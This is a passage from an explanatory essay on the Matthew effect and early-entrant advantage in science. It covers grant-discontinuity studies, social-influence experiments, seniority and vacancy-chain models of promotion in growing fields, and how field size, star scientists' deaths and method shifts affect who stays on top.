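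British data show a similar pattern. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, followed 814 people who reached the final stage of the Medical Research Council's early-career schemes between 2006 and 2016. About half won funding. The winners later brought in considerably more research income, but overall they had no more publications or citations than the losers. Women who won had more citations than women who lost, but there was no such difference among men. Interviews with award holders suggested that protected time and mentoring schemes for women might be part of the reason.

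This is weaker evidence than the Dutch study. Stavropoulou and Viney weighted the applicants so that winners and losers resembled each other in age, past publications, earlier income and other recorded traits, rather than comparing people on either side of a cut-off. But the funding board also read the proposals, and if it preferred the better ones, the winners might have raised more money even without the award. The study also leaves out 45 rejected applicants who won an early-career award from another funder. This gives a cleaner comparison between having an award and having none, but it removes some of the losers who were best at raising money, so it probably exaggerates the income gap.

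Both studies find that early money brings later money without a general rise in output. Stavropoulou and Viney also cite Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, who found that an American research grant of about $1.7 million produced only one extra publication over five years. These findings don't fit easily with the idea that winners pull ahead because resources make their work better. They may still be compatible with those of Way and colleagues, since a job at a strong department brings students and colleagues for decades, while a grant brings a few years of money to someone who may well have found some elsewhere.

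Sport gives a clearer view of how status can turn into opportunity. Contini and Spence (2023), in *And the award goes to…the Matthew Effect*, studied 427 ice hockey players, 74 of whom had won the Stanley Cup, the North American championship. A whole team wins the cup, so it is a poor guide to any one player's ability. Winners nevertheless played more games and spent more minutes on the ice over their careers than other players of similar ability, and they scored more points as a result. The evidence is observational, and players on good teams may differ in ways the statistics don't capture. The comparison with research is still useful because players need ice time to show their ability, much as researchers need funding.

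### Rejected applicants who kept going

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the Matthew effect comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH R01 grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. They had applied between 1990 and 2005, and the grant was worth about $1.3 million over five years. Beforehand, the two groups were indistinguishable on all eleven characteristics the study checked, including past citations and the reputation of their universities.

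Among those who remained in the NIH system, the narrow losers published a larger share of highly cited papers than the narrow winners, despite receiving on average $290,000 less from the agency in the first five years. Both groups published about the same number of papers over ten years. In the first five, 16.1 per cent of the losers' papers were among the 5 per cent most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3 per cent of the winners' papers. A similar gap remained in the following five years.

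Rejection also drove people out. A year after the decision, the share of narrow losers who were still active was 11.2 percentage points lower than the share of winners. These departures may explain the losers' success. If the weakest losers gave up while the weakest winners carried on with their grants, the remaining losers would look better on average even if none of them had improved.

Wang and colleagues tested whether drop-out explained the narrow losers' advantage by removing people from the winners' group until both groups had the same drop-out rate. To favour the winners as much as possible, they removed those with the fewest hits and the most papers, which raised the hit rate of the rest. The losers' odds of a hit were still about 17 per cent higher, so drop-out may explain part of the difference but apparently not all of it. A further check suggests that the winners had not simply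 become complacent. Applicants who had scored well above the line, and who started with better records than the narrow losers, did about as well as those losers over the next ten years.

Nobody knows what the losers did differently. Wang and colleagues checked whether they had switched topics, changed universities, found better collaborators or attempted more novel work. The only clue was that the losers tended to move into fashionable topics, but controlling for this did not shrink the gap. More effort or determination might explain it, but publication databases don't record either.

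The result deserves some caution. The headline figures compare papers, and each scientist wrote many of them, so there are fewer independent observations than papers. The regression-discontinuity estimates, which are better evidence of cause and effect, are only just statistically significant. When Wang and colleagues equalised the drop-out rates and counted hits per person, the losers' lead was no longer statistically significant.

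The gap in NIH money between American winners and losers had vanished by the second five years, while the Dutch funding gap was still widening in the eighth year. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the American ones cover scientists who stayed in the system, while the Dutch averages include everyone who never applied again, counted as receiving no further money. The American applicants were probably also more secure, since they were already leading their own research, whereas the Dutch applicants had only recently finished their PhDs.

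In all of the studies, a narrow rejection made people more likely to stop competing. This could matter a great deal in a small field with only one or two funders, where a rejected applicant has nowhere else to apply. The early entrants who remain visible decades later would then include many who happened to win their first grant and a few who lost but persisted.

### Success handed out at random

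Experimenters can separate the effect of early success from that of talent by giving out early success at random. No funder in these studies did this with careers, so the experimental evidence comes from songs, crowdfunding and petitions.

The best-known example is the Music Lab, a website that also supplied the song data used by Gelastopoulos and colleagues. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts invited 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the song and band names. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Each world's download counts started at zero, so the same songs had eight separate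 chances to become popular.

Popularity was more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among listeners who chose independently. It was also less predictable, since a song could succeed in one world and flop in another. Both effects grew when Salganik and colleagues listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Quality still mattered, if measured by a song's popularity among the independent listeners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for the rest.

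*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalyzed the same data, splitting each decision into two steps. Download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after listening to it. If researchers behave the same way, an early entrant's reputation makes them more likely to open her papers but doesn't affect how they judge the contents. That would still be a large advantage in a field that produces more papers than anyone can read.

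Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts next inverted the true popularity ranking of the songs and showed the false ranking to new participants. In this experiment, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* and involving 12,207 people, the false popularity of most songs gradually became real. This did not happen for the market as a whole, so there are limits to how far a false reputation can sustain itself.

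An undeserved lead can also correct itself. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how this could happen if enough people ignore popularity and choose what is best. Suppose the weaker of two papers has 80 per cent of the citations so far. A fifth of new authors cite the better paper on its merits, and the rest cite the two papers in proportion to their existing citations. The better paper then gets 36 per cent of new citations, 20 from the independent authors and 16 from the followers. Its share of all citations rises, which brings it more followers, and it eventually overtakes the weaker paper. But the outcome depends less on how many authors follow the crowd than on how strongly they favour the leading paper. If the same followers always cited whichever paper was ahead, the better paper's share would stay at 20 per cent.

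Other experiments took place on real websites. In the best known, reported in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014), van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues gave money to 100 of 200 new projects with no backers on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Later, 70 per cent of the chosen projects attracted donations from other people, compared with 39 per cent of the rest. The team ran similar experiments on the review site Epinions, on Wikipedia and on the petition site Change.org.

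They also tried giving more, but twice the initial funding did not bring twice the later success, unlike in the example where Anna and Ben each gained 10 per cent a year. In University College London's announcement, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), Soong Moon Kang says that the initial boost is what matters, and that help has much more effect on those who start with very little. This matches the larger benefit that less established scientists received from a Howard Hughes appointment. It also suggests that going from no recognition to some is worth more than going from some to a lot.

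The petitions show how weak the feedback can be. In 2014 the team added 12 signatures to each of 100 petitions. These gained an average of 2.32 more, compared with 1.74 for petitions that received none, a difference that could have been chance. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, repeated the test with 400 petitions of their own, which started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Not counting people who signed several of them, petitions that started with 5 signatures gained 0.47 more on average, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. A starting lead of 54 signatures had grown to only 54.34. The feedback was real, but it took about 150 signatures to attract one more. The design excluded some of the usual ways popularity spreads, such as a place on the site's list of popular petitions, so the figure measures only the effect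 of seeing a larger number.

Early praise may have a more lasting effect than early criticism. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Lev Muchnik and colleagues gave a random first vote to comments on a news-sharing site, using more than 100,000 comments. Comments that began with a positive vote attracted more positive votes. Those that began with a negative vote also attracted more negative votes, but other users added enough positive ones to offset the effect. If academics behave similarly, a field will correct unfair criticism of someone more readily than excessive praise. This may not help people whom nobody has noticed.

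The experiment closest to a scientific career is Restivo and van de Rijt's *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* (2012). They gave a "barnstar", an informal badge of thanks that any Wikipedia user can award, to randomly chosen volunteers from the site's most productive 1 per cent of contributors. The recipients' productivity was 60 per cent higher than the control group's, and they were six times as likely to receive further barnstars from other people. The experiment can't show whether the extra awards were a response to the first badge or to the extra work. Either way, recognition made people work harder, an effect that studies of citations to old papers can't detect.

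These experiments are an imperfect guide to careers. Most lasted weeks, and clicking on a song takes little effort, while hiring a professor is expensive and hard to undo. Employers and funders have more reason than teenagers on a music site to check quality for themselves, but they also make far fewer decisions, so there are fewer chances for later decisions to correct a mistake.

### How often leaders stay ahead

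Kwiek and Roszka's Polish data did not show whether the most productive tenth of scientists were the same people throughout. In *Quantifying lifetime productivity changes*, Kwiek and Szymula (2025) answered that question for a much larger group of 320,564 scientists in 38 countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years. They ranked each scientist against others in the same discipline at the same career stage, giving more weight to papers in prestigious journals.

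Of the scientists in the top tenth in mid-career (15 to 24 years after their first publication), 52 per cent had already been there in the early stage (5 to 14 years after it). Of those in the top tenth in the late stage, 54 per cent had been there in mid-career. If earlier rank had no bearing on later rank, both figures would have been 10 per cent. Among the mid-career leaders, 84 per cent had started in the top three tenths, and only 162 people, or 0.5 per cent, had started in the bottom tenth.

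Large falls in output were just as unusual. Of the roughly 32,000 scientists in the top tenth early on, 82 had dropped to the bottom tenth by mid-career. Merton described a ratchet effect in reputation, and output seems to follow a similar pattern.

Kwiek told Times Higher Education, in *Late blooming in STEM careers 'almost never happens'* (2026), that papers lead to grants, which pay for people and equipment that bring in more grants. This resource-based account of cumulative advantage may be right, but lasting differences in talent or energy would produce the same figures, as the urn example showed. More encouragingly, Kwiek also noted that nearly half of the leaders at each stage are new.

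Earlier national studies found similar rates. Kwiek and Szymula cite a study of 497 French physicists in which 66 per cent of the most productive quarter remained in that quarter between 1986 and 1997. In an Italian study of nearly 2,900 top performers, 55 per cent were still at the top in the next four-year period, and 35 per cent stayed there for all three periods studied.

Persistence varied somewhat between disciplines. In mathematics and physics, 57 to 58 per cent of mid-career leaders had been leaders early on, compared with 48 per cent in computer science. Leaders may change more often in a fast-changing discipline, though a ten-point difference is weak evidence for this. Weighting papers by journal prestige may also work poorly for computer science, because much of its important work appears at conferences.

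All these rates probably overstate how safe an early lead is. Kwiek and Szymula included only people who had published for at least 25 years and were still active in 2023, which excludes a star who left for industry after 15 years. They also ranked scientists only against others at the same career stage who had lasted as long, so an early entrant could stay in the top tenth of her own generation for forty years while a larger, better-funded cohort overtook her.

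## How a growing field creates senior posts

Growth alone can turn early entrants into senior figures, even if they have no particular talent and there is no Matthew effect, in which success brings further success. In a growing field that filled its leading posts purely by length of service, regardless of citations, prizes or grants, newcomers would soon outnumber the early entrants, who would become its senior members.

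### The seniority formula

Suppose a field has N members on the day Anna joins, all of whom joined before her. If people leave at a rate d, regardless of how long they have been there, N × e^(−dT) of these predecessors remain after T years. If membership grows at a rate g after allowing for departures, the field has N × e^(gT) members by then. Dividing the first number by the second gives the share of members who joined before Anna:

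e^(−(g+d)T)

If the most senior tenth of members hold the leading posts, Anna gets one when the share of members senior to her falls to a tenth. That takes ln(10)/(g + d) years, where g is the field's continuous growth rate and d is the continuous rate at which members leave. If 5 per cent of members leave each year and the field grows by 25 per cent a year, d is 0.051 and g is 0.223, so Anna needs about 8.4 years. If the field grows by only 5 per cent a year, she needs about 23.

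If the field has 100 members when Anna joins and grows by 25 per cent a year, it has about 650 after 8.4 years. About 65 of the original 100 remain, and they make up a tenth of the field.

N cancels out in the division, so the wait doesn't depend on the size of the field when someone joins. If growth continues at the same rate, Ben, who joins ten years after Anna, also waits 8.4 years. Under steady exponential growth, every cohort has the same prospects, and those prospects are better if the field grows faster after they join.

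Such a field would still appear to reward pioneers, because at any moment all of its leaders would have joined when it was less than a sixth of its present size. A list of leaders and their starting dates therefore can't show whether they rose through cumulative advantage or just by staying. Comparing how long successive cohorts took to reach the top would be more informative. If Anna's cohort took eight years and Ben's took twenty, even though growth had not slowed, seniority alone could not explain the difference.

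More people also stay in a fast-growing field long enough to reach a senior post. If 5 per cent leave each year, about 65 per cent of a cohort remain after 8.4 years, but only 31 per cent after 23.

### Joining before a slowdown

No field can grow by 25 per cent a year forever. The table shows what happens if growth drops to 5 per cent and stays there.

| When someone joins | Years to reach the top tenth | Share of the cohort still there |
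|---|---|---|
| At least 8.4 years before the slowdown | 8.4 | 65% |
| 5 years before | 14.3 | 48% |
| 2 years before | 19.5 | 37% |
| At the slowdown or later | 23 | 31% |

Each year of fast growth that a newcomer misses adds about a year and nine months to the wait.

People who join just before growth slows fall furthest short of what they had reason to expect. They could see colleagues reaching senior posts in about eight years, but will need almost three times as long. Those who join later wait just as long, but can see that growth is slow before they commit.

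A booming field will have recruited most of its members shortly before growth slows. If it has been growing at 25 per cent a year, about 56 per cent of them will have joined in the previous three years. These recent entrants face a wait of roughly 18 to 23 years for a senior post.

### Promotion in growing and stationary populations

The demographer Nathan Keyfitz developed a more realistic version of this argument in 1973, using actual death rates and a fixed retirement age. The main result, as given in Keyfitz and Caswell's *Applied Mathematical Demography* (2005), is that each one-percentage-point drop in population growth delays promotion to a middle-level post by 2.3 years.

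A simplified calculation, in which everyone works for exactly 45 years, gives nearly the same answer. If the population is constant, people have as many colleagues below them as above them after 22.5 years. If it grows by 1 per cent a year, they reach that point after about 20.

The same change in growth rate affects the wait for a leading post much less in a fast-growing field. In the seniority formula, a drop from 5 to 4 per cent adds 2.4 years to the wait, while a drop from 25 to 24 per cent adds about three months.

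Departures can make up for slow growth. Cantrell and Clark, in *Individual mobility, population growth and labor force participation*, extended Keyfitz's model and found that earlier retirement speeds up promotion. That helps little in a young field, where hardly anyone is near retirement and the leading members may also be the least likely to quit. Departures matter much more when growth is slow. If none of Anna's predecessors ever left, she would wait 47 years instead of 23 at 5 per cent growth, and 10.3 years instead of 8.4 at 25 per cent.

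Keyfitz's approach ranks people by how many others are older or younger than they are. Arthur (1979), in *Age and Earnings in the Labor Market*, objected that seniority also depends on how many posts exist at each level. He pictured the posts as a staircase, with each step as wide as the number of posts at that level. Employers fill it from the top in order of preference, so the number of people they prefer to a given worker must equal the number of posts above that worker's.

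If extra people arrive whom employers prefer to Anna, the number of levels she drops is their number divided by the number of posts at each level. For example, 50 such people would push her down half a level if each level has 100 posts, or two levels if each has 25. Senior levels usually have fewer posts, so the same number of arrivals would push her down more levels later in her career.

Arthur studied what would happen when the large generation born after the Second World War filled the labour market. If employers promote by age alone, people older than that generation lose nothing. Those born just after it do worst, because their careers lag until its members retire, and then advance quickly. People forty years younger are hardly affected.

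A research boom creates a similar bulge of people who joined around the same time. Arthur's model suggests that the worst time to join is just after the boom, while under the seniority formula everyone who joins after it waits equally long. They differ because the formula assumes a constant rate of leaving, so it does not account for the boom generation retiring together. Arthur's version is more plausible over a whole working life, although he did not test it on data.

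### Vacancy chains

A new senior post can help more people than the one who gets it. The sociologist Harrison White built *Chains of Opportunity* (1970) on this idea. The person who fills the new post leaves an old one empty. Someone else then fills that post and leaves another empty. This vacancy chain ends when an employer hires someone from outside the system or abolishes the last empty post.

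The length of the chain depends on how often employers hire from outside the field. If outsiders fill a third of vacancies, a new post leads to three moves on average, two of them by people already in the field. If outsiders fill half, a new post leads to two moves on average, one of them by someone already in the field.

Vacancy chains also spread the benefits of growth between organisations. Cohen, in *The Ecological Dynamics of Careers*, extended White's model to the founding, closure and merger of organisations. A new organisation creates jobs for the people it hires and openings at the places they leave. Data on job moves in one industry generally supported the theory. In a small research field, a new institute could therefore help people who never work there. Its closure would hurt people elsewhere, because its senior staff would compete with them for posts.

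The model fits some careers better than others. *No Vacancies?* (2020) contrasts "job-pull" systems, in which an opening triggers a move, with "person-push" systems, in which people can move without one. Many universities promote lecturers to professor when their record is good enough, even if no chair is vacant. A field can therefore gain professors faster than it gains institutes to direct or grant programmes to run.

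### Economists who graduated in good and bad years

In the seniority formula, everyone starts at the bottom and only growth after entry matters. Evidence from economics suggests that the number of jobs available in the year of entry also has a lasting effect.

Oyer (2006), in *The Macro-Foundations of Microeconomics*, followed 2,393 economists from seven American PhD programmes who looked for jobs between 1979 and 2004. Better economists tend to get better first jobs, so comparing people by their first job would mix up luck and ability. But the number of academic jobs advertised varies from year to year, largely with the economy and university budgets, and Oyer used this variation to isolate the part of a first job that was luck. He found no sign that students timed their job search to suit the market, or that the number of candidates rose and fell with demand.

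When the number of advertised academic jobs rose by a tenth of its 1980 level, a graduate's chance of getting a tenure-track job (one that can become permanent) at a ranked university rose by almost 3 percentage points. About half the graduates started in such a job. Getting one because the market was strong raised the chance of holding one in a later year by about 55 points. The margin of error is more than 40 points either way, but a big effect is believable because, in any given year, only 1 or 2 per cent of the people in these jobs had not held one the year before.

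The lucky graduates probably also did better research. Oyer estimates that a job at a university ranked about thirtieth rather than fiftieth leads to roughly one extra paper over ten years for someone who publishes 10 to 15. Several of his estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance, and he found no relationship when he counted papers after seven years instead of ten. Still, the result agrees with Way and colleagues' finding on the effect of working at a prestigious university.

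The effects of luck at entry may last longer in academia than elsewhere. *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults*, a review of young workers in general, finds that the initial damage from starting in a recession tends to fade after ten to fifteen years. The effects Oyer estimated also weakened somewhat as careers went on. But academics seldom change employers, and someone who spends five years mostly teaching may find it hard to return to a research university.

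A person who joins a field at the end of its boom has plenty of first jobs to choose from, and a good one has lasting benefits. But many people are already ahead of them in the queue for senior posts, and few new posts will open. Oyer's data can't show whether the advantage or the disadvantage is stronger, because he measured the ranking of people's employers, not whether they held leadership posts. He also studied an established discipline in which demand rose and fell, not a new field that grew many times over and then slowed.

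### American mathematicians after the Soviet influx

In American mathematics in the 1990s, strong competitors arrived while the number of posts hardly changed. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the collapse of the Soviet Union, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 had published a median of 13 papers between 1978 and 1991, compared with 3 for American mathematicians. The American mathematics departments that trained PhD students had 6,008 full-time staff with doctorates in 1990–91, and only 139 more four years later.

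When the Soviet Union collapsed, Soviet mathematicians joined Arthur's staircase ahead of most Americans, and almost nobody added any steps. Borjas and Doran (2012) measured the results in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. Soviet mathematicians had long worked in isolation and were strong in differential equations but had published little in statistics, so Borjas and Doran could compare Americans who suddenly faced Soviet competition with Americans who faced hardly any.

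The quarter of Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet work published about 4,000 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, a fifth fewer than expected from their earlier careers. The quarter with the least overlap published more than expected.

Young mathematicians suffered most. In the first ten years of a career, complete overlap with Soviet research roughly tripled the rate at which people stopped publishing, compared with no overlap. Among people with ten or more years of experience, the increase was much smaller and could have been chance. Most people were far from complete overlap. Even among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation with the Soviet mix of fields was 0.63.

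Younger mathematicians whose department later hired a Soviet émigré were also about 10 percentage points more likely to move, usually to a weaker institution. Older ones were no more likely to move. Borjas and Doran acknowledge that some departments may have hired an émigré because a young mathematician had already failed to get tenure.

The loss of output was no smaller in 2000–2008 than in the 1990s. Borjas and Doran attribute this to the difficulty of returning to research after a few years away. If they are right, a temporary shortage of posts can permanently harm people who are junior at the time.

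The émigrés competed for journal space and the attention of other mathematicians as well as for jobs, and comparisons between countries suggest that competition in both the job market and the journals mattered. American mathematics as a whole lost little, because the émigrés' papers roughly replaced the papers American mathematicians didn't write.

The case is almost the opposite of a young, fast-growing field. A discipline with 6,000 posts that grew by 25 per cent a year would create 336 new ones in under three months. A field growing that fast can take in many strong newcomers before they displace anyone.

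### Outsiders, ability and a fixed number of posts

Under the seniority formula, all leading posts go to people who have risen within the field, but a new institute may prefer a director with a reputation from an older discipline. If outsiders take half the leading posts, Anna has to reach the most senior twentieth of the field instead of the most senior tenth. Her wait rises from 8.4 to 10.9 years at 25 per cent growth, and from 23 to 30 years at 5 per cent.

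*Years of Service and Probability of Promotion* draws on a survey of a large random sample of American private firms, and finds that seniority matters for promotion independently of productivity, even where there is no union. Research employers probably give more weight to a candidate's record. Arthur gives Formula One drivers as an extreme case where only ability counts. Where both seniority and ability matter, able latecomers can overtake people who joined earlier, so some people wait much less time than the formula implies while others never get a leading post.

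The most important assumption is that the number of leading posts grows as fast as the field. Suppose these posts make up a tenth of the field when Anna joins, but then grow by 10 per cent a year while the field grows by 25 per cent. Anna waits 15.7 years for a leading post. Ben, who joins ten years later, waits 24.4 years because far more people are ahead of him for each post. The cohorts no longer have equal prospects, although promotion still depends only on seniority.

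If the number of senior posts is fixed, growth doesn't help people reach them. Suppose a field has ten important positions, such as seats on the main funding committee, and gives them to its ten longest-serving members. Anna joins with 20 people ahead of her and needs half of them to leave, which takes about 13.5 years. Ben joins with 300 people ahead of him and would have to wait 66 years. Ben may be as good as Anna but miss out because the seats were filled before he arrived, which is another example of Merton's forty-first chair.

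## Whether growth protects or erodes the lead of early entrants

When a field grows tenfold, an early entrant has about ten times as many potential readers and competitors. Whether her lead grows or shrinks depends partly on the measure used.

### Bigger numbers and smaller shares

With Newman's exponent of 0.78 for network theory, Price's model implies that when the field grows tenfold, an early paper's citations rise by a factor of 10^0.78, or about 6. The field's total citations rise tenfold, so the paper's share of them falls to about 60 per cent of what it was.

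The table follows the 24th and 240th papers in a field that grows from 2,400 papers to 24,000.

| | Field of 2,400 papers | Field of 24,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of the 24th paper | 227 | 1,402 |
| Citations of the 240th paper | 32 | 227 |
| Gap between them | 195 | 1,175 |
| 24th paper's share of all citations | 0.41% | 0.26% |

The 24th paper's lead has grown sixfold, while its share of the field's citations has fallen by more than a third. Growth could therefore be described as entrenching the pioneers or diluting them, depending on whether one measures lead or share.

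The first 2,400 papers make up a tenth of the enlarged field but together have a little over 70 per cent of its citations. If authors cited earlier papers at random, those papers would have about a third.

These figures leave out ageing. If nobody cited the 24th paper again after the field reached 2,400 papers, its share would drop to 0.04 per cent instead of 0.26. Most real papers probably fall in between.

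A large citation total helps an early entrant when a hiring committee compares CVs, but their share of the field's citations is a better guide to how much they still influence what others work on.

### The most-cited papers in large fields

Price's model assumes that authors choose which papers to cite by the same rule however large their field becomes, but real authors may change their habits as it grows. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. They measured a field's size by the number of papers it published in a year, and found that the most-cited papers were harder to displace in larger fields.

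Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. The first is that readers with too much to read stop judging each paper on its merits and instead classify it by its relation to famous papers, so authors cite those papers to show where their own work belongs. The second is that new ideas interfere with one another, which Chu and Evans compare to dropping sand on a pile. When the grains fall slowly, a single grain can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small slides disrupt one another and none spreads far.

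One study compared the ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers in one year with the ranking in the next. The correlation was about 0.25 in fields that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields that published 100,000. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order never changed.

In the largest fields, the top 1 per cent of papers also received, on average, as many citations as in the previous year, while papers just outside that group lost about 17 per cent a year. At that rate, a paper that received 100 citations in one year would receive about 16 ten years later.

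Citations were also more concentrated. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 0.1 per cent of papers received 1.5 per cent of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 5.7 per cent. But the top 0.1 per cent contains more papers when the field is larger. If the pool of papers available to cite also grew about tenfold, the average top paper's share of citations fell by more than half even as the group's share rose, much as in Price's model.

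Newcomers' papers were less likely to ever join the elite, and those that did rose much faster in larger fields. Among papers from 1980, the ones that reached the top 0.1 per cent typically took nine years in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in a field publishing 100,000. In a very large field, a paper apparently has to rise quickly to reach the elite at all.

Chu and Evans also counted highly disruptive papers, which later authors cite without also citing the earlier work behind them. These made up 8.8 per cent of new papers (88 a year) in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year, and 0.6 per cent (600 a year) in fields publishing 100,000. A newcomer to a large field is therefore less likely to write a highly disruptive paper, but early entrants there face a greater number of serious challengers.

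Large fields also tend to be old, so the effects of size and age are hard to separate. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, concede that they can't directly rule out an explanation based on time, in which a young field tries several directions, settles on a fruitful one and then grows because of it. When they controlled for the calendar year and for differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Without those controls, the figures imply a rise of about 0.25, so size explains perhaps a third of the pattern.

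Some of the remaining effect may be statistical. In a small field, a few citations either way can reorder the top 50. In a large field, the leading papers have so many citations that chance hardly changes their ranks, even if authors cite in the same way. This could explain the stable rankings, but not why only the leading papers keep their citations from year to year.

There is also evidence that veteran authors, like newcomers, cite famous papers more as their field grows. In electrical and electronic engineering, a citation by the same author was about 2 percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1 per cent when the field was ten times larger. The field's current size mattered far more than its size when the author entered it.

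AI tools may strengthen the pattern. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes Evans and colleagues' analysis of 41 million papers, in which authors who wrote with AI published more than three times as many articles as those who did not. The tools also favoured established fields over new ideas. Prolific authors may have been quicker to adopt AI, but more papers and safer topics would both help work that is already famous.

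If a field's most famous papers stay the same for decades, that doesn't mean the people who wrote them have kept their power. The most-cited article in molecular biology, published in 1976, describes a method for measuring small amounts of protein and has ranked first every year since 1982. Thousands of laboratories cite it because they use the method, so its citation count doesn't show who runs the field's institutes or sits on its grant panels.

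### What happens after a star scientist dies

A better test of personal influence would be to remove a leading scientist from a field and see who enters it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) came close to this by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61.

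They started with the papers each scientist published as last author, the usual position for the head of a laboratory, in the last five years of life. They then found other papers on the same subject using the software that suggests related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The software compares titles, abstracts and keywords, and does not use citations or collaborations. This produced 3,076 small subfields, with an average of 76 papers each by the time the scientist died.

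The comparison group was 31,142 subfields built in the same way around papers by stars who had not died. The paired papers came from the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations. The two groups of subfields had developed similarly before the deaths, so any later difference between them was probably due to the loss of the star.

After a star scientist died, and relative to the comparison group, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers, so total output rose by about 5 per cent, though that increase could be due to chance.

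The extra papers were unusually good, at least as measured by citations. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked among the most-cited 1 per cent in biomedicine rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. If the stars' presence had been holding these papers back, each star was keeping out about one in thirteen papers by non-collaborators, and more than a quarter of those in the top 1 per cent.

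Most of the growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield. The star's existing rivals contributed much less. The outsiders were mostly established scientists, and they worked on the subfield's central questions using newer ideas from elsewhere.

Stars rarely had the formal power to keep outsiders out of their fields. Of the 452 stars, only three sat on NIH funding panels and three edited journals in the five years before their deaths. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to challenge a dominant figure. Consistent with this, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 per cent after the death of a star with above-average citations, and by less than 4 per cent after the death of a less cited one.

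Surviving allies may have been more effective at keeping outsiders out. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 14 per cent in subfields where relatively few of the star's collaborators had served on funding panels, but showed no sign of a rise where more of them had. Outsiders also seemed less willing to enter subfields with a narrow range of topics. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because subfields with well-placed allies may differ in other ways.

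Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars stay on top somewhat longer than is good for their fields. The study suggests that high status protects an early entrant while she remains active, and that her collaborators inherit only part of that protection. But it covers very small subfields of a very large discipline, with many qualified people working in nearby areas. A new field may have few such people nearby, so the death or departure of its leader could simply shrink it.

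### When expertise goes out of date

A scientist can also lose ground while she is still working. Azoulay and colleagues note that researchers, among them Levin, Stephan and Walker in 1995, have found little evidence that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. They were testing a version of the physicist Max Planck's belief that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. Age may matter less than success with methods that the field later abandons.

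Machine learning offers a test. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, performed so well that researchers soon turned from older statistical methods to deep learning, which uses large neural networks. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) took 5,359 researchers who had published at least once at either of the field's two leading conferences between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers at those conferences until 2022.

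They scored each researcher's persistence from 0 to 100 by how closely the year's papers resembled their earlier ones. They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations against those of other papers from the same conference and year. After 2012, a researcher whose persistence was 10 points higher had an impact about 1.8 percentile points lower. This penalty did not exist before 2013 and stayed close to zero until 2015, so skills lost their value gradually.

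This effect is small, and the same 10-point increase in persistence was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year. When Bao and colleagues multiplied each researcher's output by its average impact, the more persistent researchers were still ahead. A researcher who kept to her old methods could therefore continue adding to her total even as each new paper had less impact.

Declining topic popularity may explain about a fifth of the impact penalty for persistent researchers. The penalty shrank by that much when Bao and colleagues compared papers on the same topic in the same year. In a separate comparison of 926 matched pairs, the more persistent researchers had an impact about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

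The researchers with the most papers were the slowest to change direction. Persistence was about 3 points higher for each extra paper someone had published the year before, while high citations in that year made much less difference. Staying with the same methods is rational if switching means publishing less for a while, but it means that newcomers with less to lose can gain on the leaders while the leaders are still active.

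Researchers whose work before 2013 was close to deep learning published more after it took over and had less need to change their research. Being early is most valuable to researchers whose speciality turns out to be the one the field moves toward, but in 2005 it would have been hard to know which speciality that was.

### How fields change as they age

Even without a revolution, a mature field may need different people from a new one. In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021) looked for common stages in the development of 175 fields. They used about 1.5 million papers from arXiv, where researchers post their work online, and measured each field by its share of all new papers. Of the 72 fields with at least ten years of activity and a single peak well inside the period studied, most rose quickly and declined more slowly.

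The first papers in a field had an average of two authors, compared with 4.5 for papers from its late decline. Early authors also published in more fields over their careers, about 17 compared with about 8 for late authors. The skills that help someone start a field, such as combining ideas from distant subjects, may therefore be less useful once the field consists of large specialist teams. But teams were growing across science during the same decades, which probably accounts for some of the difference in team size.

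The study also found that early papers tended to come near the start of their authors' careers, and that these authors eventually published about twice as much as late entrants. Survivorship bias is a serious problem here because Singh and colleagues told authors apart using ORCID, a system of personal identifiers that began in 2012. A pioneer from the 1990s appears in the data only if she was still around to register two decades later, so the pioneers in the data naturally have long careers.

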